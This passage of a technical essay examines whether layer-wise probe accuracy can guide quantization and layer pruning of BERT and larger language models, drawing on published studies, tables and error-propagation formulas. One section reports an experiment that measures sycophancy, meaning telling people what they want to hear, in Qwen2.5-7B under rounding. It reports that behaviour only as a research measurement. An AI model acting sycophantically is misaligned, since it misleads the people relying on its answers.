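Other work on BERT supports the same conclusion. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base to tag names in the same news articles, rounded its weights and scored the model's own labels. They compared using one range (a minimum and maximum) for a whole block of weight matrices with using about 128 separate ranges in each layer.

| Bits per weight | F1, shared range | Share of full score | F1, 128 ranges | Share of full score |
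| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 95.00 | 100% | 95.00 | 100% |
| 4 | 89.86 | 95% | 94.90 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 84.92 | 89% | 94.78 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 54.50 | 57% | 91.06 | 96% |

Even the cruder method at 2 bits kept more of its score than uniform 5-bit rounding did in the July experiment. With separate ranges, an uneven budget had almost no room to improve the score. A mixed plan of the same size as the 3-bit model scored 94.55, slightly below the uniform plan's 94.78. *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization* (Bondarenko, 2021) also found that storing BERT's weights at very low bit widths reduced accuracy only a little. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a test of a newer model, Qwen 3.5 9B, in which 8-bit rounding caused almost no loss of quality and 4-bit rounding left quality at about 90%, depending on the measure.

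The methods in these comparisons differ. In the Q-BERT study, Shen and colleagues retrained the model with its rounded weights, which lets the remaining layers adapt to the errors, and practical 4-bit methods give extreme weights special treatment. The July author did neither, but used column ranges at least as fine as Q-BERT's, so coarse ranges probably don't explain the difference.

The probe itself may have failed. "Re-running the probes" could mean training new ones on the rounded model's hidden states or applying the old ones unchanged. An old probe can fail because rounding has shifted the states, even when a new probe could read them well. *Study 2 results* (August 2026), a test of how rounding affects what probes read from a model, reports that the experimenter trained the probes at full precision and froze them before collecting any states from the rounded versions. If the July author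 did the same, the 16 to 41% measures how well old probes work on shifted states, and the information about names could still have been there.

The scores on tweets are another hint that something unusual happened. Uniform and reversed rounding both kept 41% of the full-precision score, and the author could not explain why. Both plans may have broken the tagger completely. Most words in a tweet aren't part of a name, so a broken tagger that marks every word "not a name" would still score well on that label. Suppose there are five labels and the overall score is the average of their F1 scores. The broken tagger might get 0.95 for "not a name" and 0 for the other four, an average of 0.19. If the full-precision score were 0.46, any plan that broke the tagger this way would keep 41% of it.

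These figures are invented, but it is easy to compute the score of a tagger that always gives the most common label. If that score is 41%, uniform rounding to 5 bits was as destructive on this dataset as a plan that put 2 bits in the layers the map marked for protection. That would suggest a problem with the rounding or the scoring more than a limit of 5-bit weights. It would also weaken the main comparison, because much of the guided plan's lead would come from comparing it with a faulty alternative.

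### Protecting the first layers without a probe

The experiment also lacks the simplest baseline, a plan that protects the first k layers without using a probe. With a 5-bit budget and peaks at layers 4, 4 and 5, protecting every layer up to the peak and filling the remaining places with the next layers means protecting layers 1 to 6 for all three tasks. This is the same as protecting the first half of the layers, which requires no probe. The reversed plan protects the second half, so comparing the two shows only that early layers matter more than late ones for these scores.

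Even without probing, there are good reasons to expect early layers to need more bits. *MXSens* (Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rounded one layer at a time and measured how far the model's final output moved. The early layers were the most sensitive in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, which the paper attributes to errors compounding through later layers. *InfoQ* (2025), which assigns bits to the layers of the image networks ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, describes it as a widely accepted heuristic that the first layers need more bits and the last ones tolerate fewer.

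Protecting the first k layers is not always the best plan. Harma and colleagues found that the middle layers were the most sensitive in Qwen1.5-7B. Shen and colleagues estimated sensitivity from the fine-tuned name tagger's own loss and also found that the middle layers were the most sensitive, while the last three were the least. But protecting the first k layers requires no measurement, so a probe map is worth making only if it beats that heuristic.

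To separate the two, an experimenter needs a property whose probe score peaks in a late layer. The July author already had a candidate in the BERT they fine-tuned to tag names. Suppose the probe score for name tags peaks at layer 11. A plan that protects the six layers with the highest probe scores might choose layers 7 to 12, while the plan without a probe would choose layers 1 to 6. Estimates from Shen and colleagues suggest that the probe-based plan would waste bits here, because the last three layers of a similar tagger were the least sensitive.

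An engineer could instead protect every layer up to the peak. This is closer to the original argument and would cover the sensitive middle layers, but it leaves only one layer to compress heavily. Either way, the probe map of the original BERT, with its convenient peak at layer 5, describes a different model from the fine-tuned one the company would probably ship.

### Scoring the model's own answers

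In August 2026 the same author published a correction in *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*. Part of the paper repeats the exercise on personality traits in Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with 28 layers, this time scoring the model's own answers. The traits were sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), agreeableness and risk-seeking. System prompts switched each trait on or off, and the author trained probes at every layer to tell the two conditions apart. The probes did this best at layer 21 for sycophancy and layer 20 for the other two traits.

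The author then rounded one layer at a time to 2 bits and gave the model questions with two possible answers, one of which expressed the trait. Science questions of matching length served as a control, to show how much of any change was general damage. No layer harmed agreeableness or risk-seeking more than it harmed the science score, so the damage to those traits was all general. Rounding layer 19 cut sycophancy from 97% to 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and lowered the science score by 17 points. Rounding only the feed-forward part of layer 18, which processes each token separately, cut sycophancy from 97% to 44% and lowered the science score by 25 points. Rounding the attention part of layer 14 also lowered sycophancy by 25 points more than it lowered the science score.

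With about 150 questions behind each score, sampling error is around 4 points, so differences this large are unlikely to be chance, but they come from one model and one seed. The author concluded that the probe map is "actively misleading" for personality traits, because it marks layers 20 and 21 for protection while the layers that carry the trait are further back.

That verdict applies to one version of the method. The shortcut of protecting the layers with the highest probe readings failed, but the layers that did specific damage to sycophancy when crushed all come before its probe peak, as the original argument predicts. A plan that gave 8 bits to every layer up to 21 would have protected layers 14, 18 and 19. However, it would have averaged 6.5 bits per weight, because only seven layers would have been left to crush. A probe map with a late peak can therefore be roughly right and still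 leave very little room for compression.

The author also ran a part-of-speech probe for comparison. It peaked at layer 2, and rounding late layers did not affect it. The author took this as confirmation that the method still works for grammar. But if the probe read layer 2, rounding late layers could not have affected it, as in the July result. Neither post measures grammar or names in the rounded model's own answers.

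The company could easily run that test. It would fine-tune BERT to tag names, round layers 7 to 12 to 2 bits, and count how many of the model's labels change compared with uniform 5-bit rounding and with other choices of six layers. But if a classifier on layer 5 is good enough, deleting layers 6 to 12 is better than any of these plans, because those layers don't affect that classifier. Five layers at 8 bits take up a third less space than twelve layers at an average of 5 bits, and the labels are identical to those under the guided plan.

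## Removing whole layers: when a decodable answer is enough

With a classifier on layer 5 of BERT, the company can delete all the later layers without changing the labels. It could do the same with Qwen2.5-3B by attaching a classifier at layer 11 of 36, where the probe for names works best, and deleting the 25 layers after it. But if the company wants the model to write out a list of the names in a document, the same cut would probably ruin the output, because the part of the model that turns hidden states into words was trained on the output of layer 36.

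Being able to decode the answer at the cut is nearly enough when a new classifier is attached there. But if the model answers through its own remaining layers, those layers must also use the information and turn it into the right words, and a probe doesn't measure whether they do.

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) removed the feed-forward part of eight layers from two versions of Mistral-7B. One was a search model, which matches documents to queries by comparing their hidden states directly, and its average score fell only from 58.9 to 56.8. The other was a chat model, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 48.4% to zero.

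### Cutting at the probe peak

The clearest case of using probes to choose where to cut a model comes from computer security. *LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) cut two language models and then trained them to find flaws in C and C++ code. For each piece of code, the models had to identify which of about ten common weaknesses it contained, if any.

They trained a probe at every layer to predict two measures of the code's complexity, rather than to detect the weaknesses. Ordinary software can compute both measures without vulnerability labels. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code, and Halstead difficulty reflects the variety of values and variables it handles. Although the paper calls them linear probes, they were multi-layer perceptrons, small networks that can also pick up non-linear patterns. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks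 showed how much better such probes are at memorising than linear ones.

If acc(k) is the average probe accuracy at layer k, the loss at that layer is

loss(k) = max acc − acc(k),

where the maximum is over all layers. The cut goes at the layer with the smallest total loss across three datasets and both measures of complexity. Since the maximum doesn't depend on k, this is just the layer with the highest average accuracy, or the probe peak. It came at around layer 15 of 24 in BERT-large and layer 5 of 18 in Gemma-2B, a small Google model. In Gemma the loss was roughly constant from there on, so layer 5 is closer to the point where improvement stops than to a sharp peak.

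Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues removed 33.3% of BERT-large's layers and 72.2% of Gemma's with almost no loss of precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right. They report no loss, but BERT's precision fell by about 0.5% on each dataset, while Gemma's changes ranged from a loss of 0.5% to a gain of 4.6%. The shortened Gemma was also 57% smaller and took over 75% less time per sample. They then tried keeping about half as many layers. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the full model, with every model fine-tuned for the task.

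| Layers kept | DiverseVul | PrimeVul | Big-Vul |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large, 16 of 24 (probe's choice) | −0.5% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| BERT-large, 8 of 24 | −4.1% | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Gemma-2B, 5 of 18 (probe's choice) | +2.2% | −1.2% | +2.7% |
| Gemma-2B, 3 of 18 | −2.8% | −4.2% | −7.0% |

The shorter models did worse, which is some evidence that the probes chose a sensible depth. But a model with three layers lost strikingly little accuracy. Removing layers at random did far more damage, with Gemma losing at least 20% of its accuracy. That comparison is weak evidence about where to cut, though, because random removal also takes out early layers and gives the remaining ones inputs unlike those they were trained on. A better test would compare the depth the probes chose with several others, including deeper ones.

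### What fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning makes it hard to tell how much the original hidden states contributed. BERT was trained on the task for ten epochs after the cut, so the remaining layers could have learned features they originally lacked. The probes used the original model's hidden states, but they predicted complexity, not weaknesses. The result therefore shows that five pretrained layers are enough to learn this task, but not that the weaknesses were already decodable at layer 5. Training a classifier on the frozen layer-5 states would test whether they were.

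Fine-tuning may also explain why the cut Gemma sometimes beat the full one. To save memory, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues trained Gemma with a method that limits each weight update to a set number of directions, called the rank. They used a rank of 256 for the full model but 1,024 for the cut models in the table, because those needed less memory. With both at 256, the five-layer model lost 0.8% of its accuracy on DiverseVul and gained 0.5% on Big-Vul. However, when only three layers remained, a rank of 1,024 gave worse results than 256, so some of these differences may be noise.

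### Predicting accuracy before fine-tuning

The same probes also supplied an estimate of how well a model would do after fine-tuning and compression:

estimate = probe accuracy on the new dataset + β,

where β is the gap between the final score and the probe accuracy on datasets that someone has already tried. For BERT this gap was about 38 points. The probes are quick, taking at most 98 seconds per dataset for BERT against an average of 6,072 seconds for fine-tuning. For BERT the estimates were also fairly close, usually within 3 to 10 points.

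But most of the estimate comes from β. The estimate equals the average final score on the old datasets plus the difference between the probe's accuracy on the new dataset and on the old ones. Only that difference comes from probing the new data. A simpler method would ignore the probe and use the average score of the other two datasets as its guess. The table compares the two methods' average errors, in F1 points, for the uncompressed models. The comparison is approximate because the last column uses the published scores for all the weaknesses, while the published errors cover only those common to all three datasets.

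| Model | Probe for cyclomatic complexity | Probe for Halstead difficulty | No probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 4 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 12 | 9 | 7.9 |

The probes don't seem to have improved the prediction, though three datasets are too few to settle it.

The probes also could not predict damage from compression. Rounding the full Gemma to 4 bits reduced its accuracy by 10 to 22%, and β for the complexity probe fell from 23 points to 4. An engineer who had measured β only on the unrounded model would have overestimated the F1 score by about 19 points. Removing 13 layers before rounding limited the accuracy loss to at most 4.1%, perhaps because rounding errors then passed through fewer layers.

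### Choosing an answer and writing one

Two papers from 2024 seemed to show that a language model could lose a large share of its layers with little harm. Both looked for layers that barely change the hidden state, and neither used probes. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a block of layers and then briefly fine-tuned the model to "heal" the join. Llama-2-70B kept most of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, until it had lost 40 to 50% of its layers, when its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. Models in the Qwen family reached that point after losing about 20%.

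In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) removed about a quarter of the layers from several models without retraining them, and reported that the models kept roughly 90% of their performance. But there was a serious failure that this average doesn't reflect. The table shows their results for Llama2-7B beside He and colleagues' results for the chat version of Mistral-7B.

| Model | Part removed | Choosing an answer | Writing an answer |
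| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama2-7B | 9 of 32 layers | MMLU: 45.4 → 44.0 | News summaries: 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Attention in 8 layers | Five tests: 69.3 → 69.8 | Five tests: 22.3 → 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Feed-forward part of 8 layers | Five tests: 69.3 → 64.3 | Five tests: 22.3 → 0.8 |

Men and colleagues listed this as a limitation and guessed that errors build up as the model generates text. Size seemed to help, since the larger Llama2-13B's score on the same summaries fell only from 23.5 to 17.6. Gromov and colleagues also found that Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K as soon as they removed any layers. Both papers therefore contained evidence against the broad claim that deep layers do little. Later work showed that the problem is general and that fine-tuning often fails to fix it.

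### Why writing suffers more

He and colleagues explain the gap by following the damage from the hidden state to the scores for each word, and from there to the probabilities. Hidden states and scores changed little when they removed a layer, but probabilities changed a lot. If Δz is the change in the scores, the resulting change in the probabilities, measured as a KL divergence (zero when two distributions are identical), is approximately

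KL ≈ Var(Δz) / (2T²).

The variance gives more weight to words that were already likely. T is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

Suppose a model has only two possible words, each with a score of 20, and T is 1, so each word has a probability of 50%. If removing a layer changes the scores to 21 and 19, the two pairs of scores point in almost the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.999), but the first word's probability rises to 88%. The formula gives a divergence of 0.5, close to the exact value of 0.43.

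A multiple-choice test only requires a model to rank a few options, such as A to D, in one step, and He and colleagues found that removing layers often left that ranking intact. When a model writes text, however, each word it picks becomes part of the input for the next, so one bad choice affects everything that follows. If it picks an acceptable word 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of writing 100 words without a bad one.

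The part about feedback is convincing, but the role of the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, is less clear. The softmax never changes which word ranks highest, so if a model always picks the top word, any wrong choice comes from the scores themselves. Cosine similarity can also hide important changes. In the example, it is high mostly because both scores are near 20, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output.

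Feedback can't explain all of the damage either. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer. This task is much closer to multiple choice than to writing. Even so, removing 25% of the layers reduced average accuracy across three models from 72.5% to 29%. The models had lost some of their ability to calculate before any error could build up.

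Fine-tuning brought accuracy on the sums back only to 51.1%. On GSM8K, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of the cut models on math solutions written by the original models. Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before the cut, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. After more general fine-tuning, the cut Llama kept 91% of its original score on classification tests but only 63% on tests that required writing. This fits the results on code flaws, where a shortened model could relearn to classify. Relearning to calculate in several steps seems much harder, at least with a modest amount of training.

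### The measure changes which layers look important

How a model answers can change which layers seem to matter, even on the same questions. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter much when they compared the likelihoods the model gave to the possible answers. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in its score.

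Song and colleagues suggest that early layers are enough to recognise a plausible answer, while reasoning in steps and staying coherent over a long passage need the whole network. Removing any one of layers 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B lowered its GSM8K score by about 50 points or more. But layer 35 is the last layer and feeds the output directly, so removing it may harm the model's general ability to produce text more than its reasoning.

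How well a model tolerates losing layers depends on more than whether it chooses an answer or writes one. Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, began to fall as soon as they removed layers. Accuracy on MMLU held up even when the model wrote out its reasoning first, although it had less room to fall because it started at only 43%, compared with 69% without the reasoning. They took this as early evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. The calibration set or objective may matter too. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work on Llama and Qwen models in which the layers that looked redundant changed substantially with the calibration objective.

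Newer models show the same weakness. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, gave models up to 2,048 attempts at each math problem and 512 at each coding problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With half their layers removed and no retraining, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash kept only 9.4% and 5.4% of the originals' coverage, the share of problems solved. Lower reliability alone could explain such a loss, even with this many attempts. The original Qwen's answers to the hardest math problems averaged almost 5,000 tokens, and over that length even a 1% chance of a fatal error per token would make all 2,048 attempts almost certain to fail.

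*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even a few layers can cause severe failures on tests that need long reasoning, while scores on knowledge tests stay stable.

### What a probe peak justifies

If the shortened model will get a new classifier, a peak in probe accuracy is a good reason to remove all later layers, provided the probe predicts the labels the company wants. The probe can serve as that classifier, so the engineer can immediately measure the shortened model's accuracy by testing the probe on unseen text. If accuracy is almost as high a few layers earlier, cutting there may be better still. The company should test ambiguous names separately. If it plans to fine-tune the remaining layers, the peak is only a starting point, and the results for Gemma suggest that much shorter models are worth trying.

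When the model has to write its own answers, a probe peak doesn't justify removing any layer. For example, removing the last layer of Llama2-7B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.6 to 13.4. Men and colleagues traced nearly all of this increase to the layer's feed-forward part, which they think helps choose words. A probe for names could have peaked twenty layers earlier without showing that the last layer mattered. Probe results can still suggest which layers to try removing first, but the engineer has to score the shortened model's own writing on the task it will do.

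A model that picks from a fixed list of options through its own output falls in between. On multiple-choice tests, such a model can often lose a quarter of its layers without much harm. The studies that found this removed layers and measured the result, and none checked whether a probe peak would have identified the right layers to remove.

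## How rounding error reaches the probe and the output

Rounding the weights of layer 3 changes the hidden state it outputs. This change passes through the later layers and may alter the reading of a probe at layer 5 and the model's labels at layer 12. A probe map can guide compression only if such changes affect the probe and the labels in about the same way.

### Following one error through the network

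Take the last weight matrix W in layer k, whose output goes straight into the residual stream. If its input is x, its output is Wx. Rounding replaces W with W + E, where E holds the rounding errors, so the output changes by

(W + E)x − Wx = Ex.

The step size limits the entries of E, but the damage also depends on x. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, split the ratio of a matrix's output to its error, in decibels, into three parts:

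signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − N.

M is the size of the weights relative to their errors, S is how strongly the inputs line up with the weights, and N is how strongly they line up with the errors. Using fewer bits mainly lowers M. M doesn't depend on the task, but S and N do. With the same 3-bit weights, the ratio was lower on GSM8K's math problems than on encyclopedia text or common-sense questions, mostly because the math inputs lined up more strongly with the errors. The same rounded layer can therefore do more harm on one task than on another.

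Let J be the matrix that converts a small change after layer k into the resulting change at a later layer m. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream,

J = (I + A(m)) ⋯ (I + A(k+1)),

where A(j) is the response of layer j's own computation to a small change in its input, and the identity matrix I carries the change forward as it is. To first order, the hidden state at layer m changes by d = JEx. (Attention spreads errors between tokens, so these vectors should be read as holding the states of all tokens together.)

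A linear probe at layer m multiplies the state by a direction p, so its score changes by

Δscore = p·d.

Let g be the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the state at layer m, and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the loss's curvature. If the layers after m keep their full precision, then

Δloss ≈ g·d + ½ dᵀHd.

The same d appears in both formulas, but only its component along p affects the probe's score. If the later layers depend on other directions, an error can ruin either the output or the probe's score without affecting the other. Re-running a probe on the rounded model at least measures p·d. A probe map comes from the unrounded model, so it records how well p separates the classes but contains no information about d, g or H.

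For rounded weights, the gradient term should mostly cancel when averaged over many inputs. E is the same for every input, so if a small step along E changed the average loss, a step in either that direction or the opposite one would lower it, and training would not have finished. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (2024) builds on this idea. As Jokar states the theorem, the rise in perplexity is approximately the sum of each layer's squared relative weight error times a constant specific to that layer. This holds for small errors in a fully trained model. The gradient may not cancel on a new task or new text, and Zhao, Derakhshan and colleagues (2025) report in *IMPQ* that both terms affect the loss in practice.

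If the curvature term dominates, removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error and quadruples the rise in loss. Probe accuracy, however, doesn't change until p·d is large enough to push some examples across the boundary between classes.

### The same error with different margins

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, a and b. For a name, a = 1 and b = 0.1; for any other word, a = −1 and b = −0.1. The probe uses the sign of a, while the model uses the sign of b. Rounding an earlier layer adds to each number an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −u and u.

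| Largest error u | Probe wrong | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 33% |
| 3 | 33% | 48% |

At u = 0.3, the probe is still perfect because it reads a, and no error can take a from 1 to below zero. But the model reads b, which changes sign whenever its error is below −0.1, a third of the range from −0.3 to 0.3. If the model read a and the probe read b, their accuracies would swap, and the probe would wrongly indicate damage to a model that still worked perfectly. The probe and the model disagree most at moderate errors, the range where an engineer trying to save bits is likely to work.

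Even with access to both numbers, a probe would probably rely mostly on a. Ridge regression on these states gives weights in the ratio 1 to 0.1, so 99% of the probe's score comes from a. In general, a ridge probe gives more weight to directions that separate the classes widely, but the model may not use those directions.

Rounding errors also aren't always random. If the engineer rounds the hidden state to −1, 0 or 1, the probe's number doesn't change, but b always becomes 0. The model then performs at chance and is wrong half the time, even though the error in b is only 0.1, compared with a typical error of 0.17 when u = 0.3.

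Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, found this kind of deletion in real models. When they rounded hidden states without first rotating them, many small values became zero. This harmed the models' ability to retrieve information from a prompt far more than random noise of the same size did. The gradient term need not average out here either, because the error depends on the input. Protecting the directions to which the loss was most sensitive didn't repair the damage. These results concern hidden states, and rounding weights may do less of this harm.

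Even with rotation, average loss was a poor guide to the size of the damage. At the best-tuned 4-bit settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, while accuracy on questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23%. The models lost facts six to eight times as often when no other tested model answered them correctly as when all of them did, plausibly because rare facts have small margins. Ambiguous names may have small margins too. A tagger could then start mislabeling "Toronto" the hockey team long before "Toronto" the city, with little change in its average score.

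### Why a probe can survive a large change

A hidden state can change a lot without moving much along a given direction. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to 4 bits and found that the final state, from which the model scores each possible next token, rotated by 12.5° on average. Like a linear probe, the model computes each score by multiplying that state by a fixed vector, and the angle between the state and these vectors changed by only 0.16° on average.

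This is mostly geometry. If a state with n numbers rotates by a small angle α in a random direction, its angle to a fixed vector changes on average by about

α √(2 / (π(n − 1))).

For Qwen3-32B, this predicts a change about 90 times smaller than the rotation, and the measured change was 79 times smaller. For BERT, with its 768 numbers, the predicted change is about 35 times smaller than the rotation. A probe that still works after rounding is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the state is intact.

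The same geometry protects the model's output, but rounding can still change which token ranks first when the top scores are close. Rounding changed Qwen's top-ranked next token at 8 to 13% of positions, depending on the text, but lowered its average accuracy on six benchmarks by only 0.43 points. Many of those changes were presumably between tokens with nearly equal scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real errors needn't point in random directions. An error that lines up with p or g can do much more harm than the formula suggests.

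### Errors that grow on the way to the output

So far the error has been measured at the probe, but it may grow before it reaches the output. Zhou and colleagues describe its path with

R(k+1) ≈ G(k)·R(k) + Q(k),

where R(k) is the squared error entering layer k relative to the squared signal, Q(k) is the new error from rounding that layer, and G(k) is the factor by which the layer multiplies the error it receives. If G is 1.1 everywhere, an error from layer 1 of a twelve-layer model is 2.9 times larger after the other eleven layers. If G is 0.9, it shrinks to 0.3 times its original size.

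Zhou and colleagues measured these factors in Qwen3 models with 3-bit weights. Smaller models amplified errors through their middle layers, while larger ones mostly passed them on or slightly reduced them. Most of the error in the early, middle and late parts of the network was carried over from preceding layers. The difference in amplification may partly explain why the 14-billion-parameter model kept 88% of its above-chance performance at 3 bits and the 0.6-billion-parameter model only 31%, though the larger models also made smaller errors in each layer.

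The single-layer tests by Harma and colleagues measured the whole path at once. For each weight matrix, they used 128 samples of web text to calculate

sensitivity = ‖X − X′‖²,

where X is the original model's final output and X′ is the output after rounding that matrix alone. In the three models where early errors compounded, errors from late layers stayed more contained.

This measurement doesn't test for names, grammar or any other property, so the early layers of these models would look sensitive wherever names were built. If the probe for names also peaks early, a plan based on it may protect the right layers for the wrong reason. A model like Qwen1.5-7B, whose middle layers were the most sensitive, could expose this mistake. If the probe for grammar peaked in the model's first few layers, as it did in Qwen2.5-3B, a plan that protected only those layers would heavily round the most sensitive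 ones.

The distance ‖X − X′‖² also has a weakness, because it counts changes in every direction equally, including directions that don't affect the answer. Harma and colleagues used these sensitivities to assign bits. On Qwen1.5-7B, their method had a perplexity of 9.73, worse than the 9.34 and 9.17 of two methods that rotate the numbers before rounding, but its average accuracy on four tests was higher, at 57.5% against 53.7% and 56.0%.

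### Errors that later layers absorb

Later layers can also shrink an error. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the hidden state after one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and followed it through the rest of the network. Noise 1% of the state's size, chosen to match the effect of pruning, grew when added in an early layer but shrank when added in most middle or late layers. Noise of only 0.01% grew when added in any layer they tested.

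This limits the first-order derivation. The matrix J describes the network's response to very small changes, and errors of that size did accumulate. At 1%, J wrongly predicts growth for many middle and late layers, where the error shrinks. Jing and colleagues suggest that the non-linear parts of the network, such as the softmax in attention and the rescaling of hidden states, start to matter at that size. A probe placed just after a middle layer could then register damage that later layers repair.

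Their measurement may exaggerate the repair. It divides the size of the error by the size of the hidden state, which tends to grow with depth. An error of length 1 in a state of length 100 is 1%. If the later layers add exactly the same vectors with and without the noise, and the state grows to length 200, the error falls to 0.5% although nothing has corrected it. The angle between the noisy and original states shrinks for the same reason, so a smaller angle doesn't show that the error was corrected either.

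Chen and colleagues measured the two effects separately in Qwen3-32B. Over the whole network, growth of the hidden state offset 18% of the squared relative error that the layers would otherwise have added, while opposition between new and inherited errors offset 63%. When they removed this opposition in layers 17 to 48, by making each new error perpendicular to the inherited one without changing its size, the final relative error was 2.94 times larger. A version of the model with random weights had almost the same rounding error in its weights, but its final error was 5.5 times larger than the trained model's. Training therefore seems to give a network some ability to correct errors.

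The correction can act on a single direction, the case that matters most for a probe. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that when experimenters added a chosen vector to a model's residual stream, the change along that vector decayed exponentially over later layers. The model may have removed the disturbance or converted it into a change along other directions.

Jing and colleagues also tested whether absorption helps in choosing what to compress. For each layer they computed the drift ratio,

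r = relative error at the last layer / relative error where the noise was added,

and pruned less where r was high and more where it was low. With 70% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights removed, this lowered perplexity from 30.55 to 23.19, while random adjustments tuned in the same way raised it to 36.72. The benefit was uneven. On LLaMA-2-13B, the same correction cut average accuracy on seven tests from 47.4% to 39.2%. They also tuned the strength of the correction on the benchmark they used to report perplexity.

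Rounding a layer to 2 bits produces weight errors around 60% of the size of a typical weight, so the hidden state may change by much more than 1%. A network that corrects small disturbances may not be able to correct one that large, so it isn't clear how much absorption to expect.

### Rounding many layers at once

Testing one layer at a time can make every layer look safe to compress, because it misses damage that appears only when errors add up. In the two-number example, suppose rounding each layer of a twelve-layer model adds an independent error of up to 0.06 to b, and the errors neither grow nor shrink afterwards. Rounding any one layer never changes the answer, because the margin is 0.1, but rounding all twelve makes the answer wrong about 20% of the time.

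The loss formula has a similar problem. If two layers cause changes d₁ and d₂ at layer m, the curvature term becomes

½ d₁ᵀHd₁ + ½ d₂ᵀHd₂ + d₁ᵀHd₂.

The last part is the interaction. It adds to the damage when the errors reinforce each other and reduces it when they cancel.

At 4 bits, interactions between rounded weights seem fairly small. *SaturQ* (Hill, 2026) predicted the damage from rounding several layers by adding up the damage from rounding each one alone. This prediction was typically off by 7 to 21% for weights across three models, but by 35 to 283% for hidden states, because the damage levelled off as more layers were rounded. With both weights and hidden states at 4 bits, rounding one middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B raised the loss by 0.183 on average when every other layer was intact, but by only 0.022 when one of its neighbours was already rounded. Single-layer tests can therefore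 overstate the total damage as well as understate it.

Interactions may matter more at 2 bits, the width used in the July experiment for layers marked as free. Zhao and colleagues chose between 2 and 4 bits for each layer using measurements that included interactions. Their advantage over other methods generally grew as the average number of bits fell. For Llama-3.2-3B at 2.5 to 3 bits, their method gave a perplexity of 73, compared with 344 for a method that scored each layer separately from its gradient. The second method also used a rougher estimate of each layer's own sensitivity, so interactions may explain only part of the gap. Neither compressed model would be much use, since the original's perplexity is about 8.

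### When the probe-guided argument would be sound

Suppose the company keeps layers 1 to 5 of its name tagger at 8 bits, rounds layers 6 to 12 to 2 bits, and takes its labels from layer 12. The probe peak at layer 5 would justify this plan if all of the following were true:

1. The later layers get their information about names from the directions that the probe reads.
2. Names that are far from the probe's decision boundary are also far from the model's, compared with the size of the errors along each direction.
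3. Errors from layers 1 to 5 don't grow or shrink so much after layer 5 that the probe gives a misleading picture of their effect on the labels.
4. The errors from layers 6 to 12, all rounded together, are too small to change the labels.

Removing the probe's direction and measuring the effect on the labels would help test condition 1. Testing the others requires rounding the model and examining its output. Only condition 4 makes the later layers safe to compress, and no measurement at layer 5 can test it.

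If the company takes its labels from a classifier at layer 5 instead, the probe is the output, so all four conditions hold or no longer matter. Similarly, a fine-tuned BERT tagger usually computes its labels with a linear classifier on layer 12. That classifier is a probe that uses exactly the directions the output depends on, with the right margins. But its accuracy before rounding doesn't show which of the twelve layers can tolerate rounding to 2 bits. To find that out, the engineer has to round the layers and count the labels that change.

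## Evidence that models ignore information a probe can read

A probe map can justify rounding the later layers of a name tagger only if those layers get their information about names from the directions the probe reads. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether models depend on information that probes can read. They withhold or alter the information and measure the effect on the output. Often the output barely changed. Sometimes this shows that the model did not use the information, but in other cases the experiment may have failed to remove it, or removed it too late to matter.

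### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help with the task there, because it is the same in every example. They then froze the networks and trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences. (These probes had a hidden layer, so they weren't linear.)

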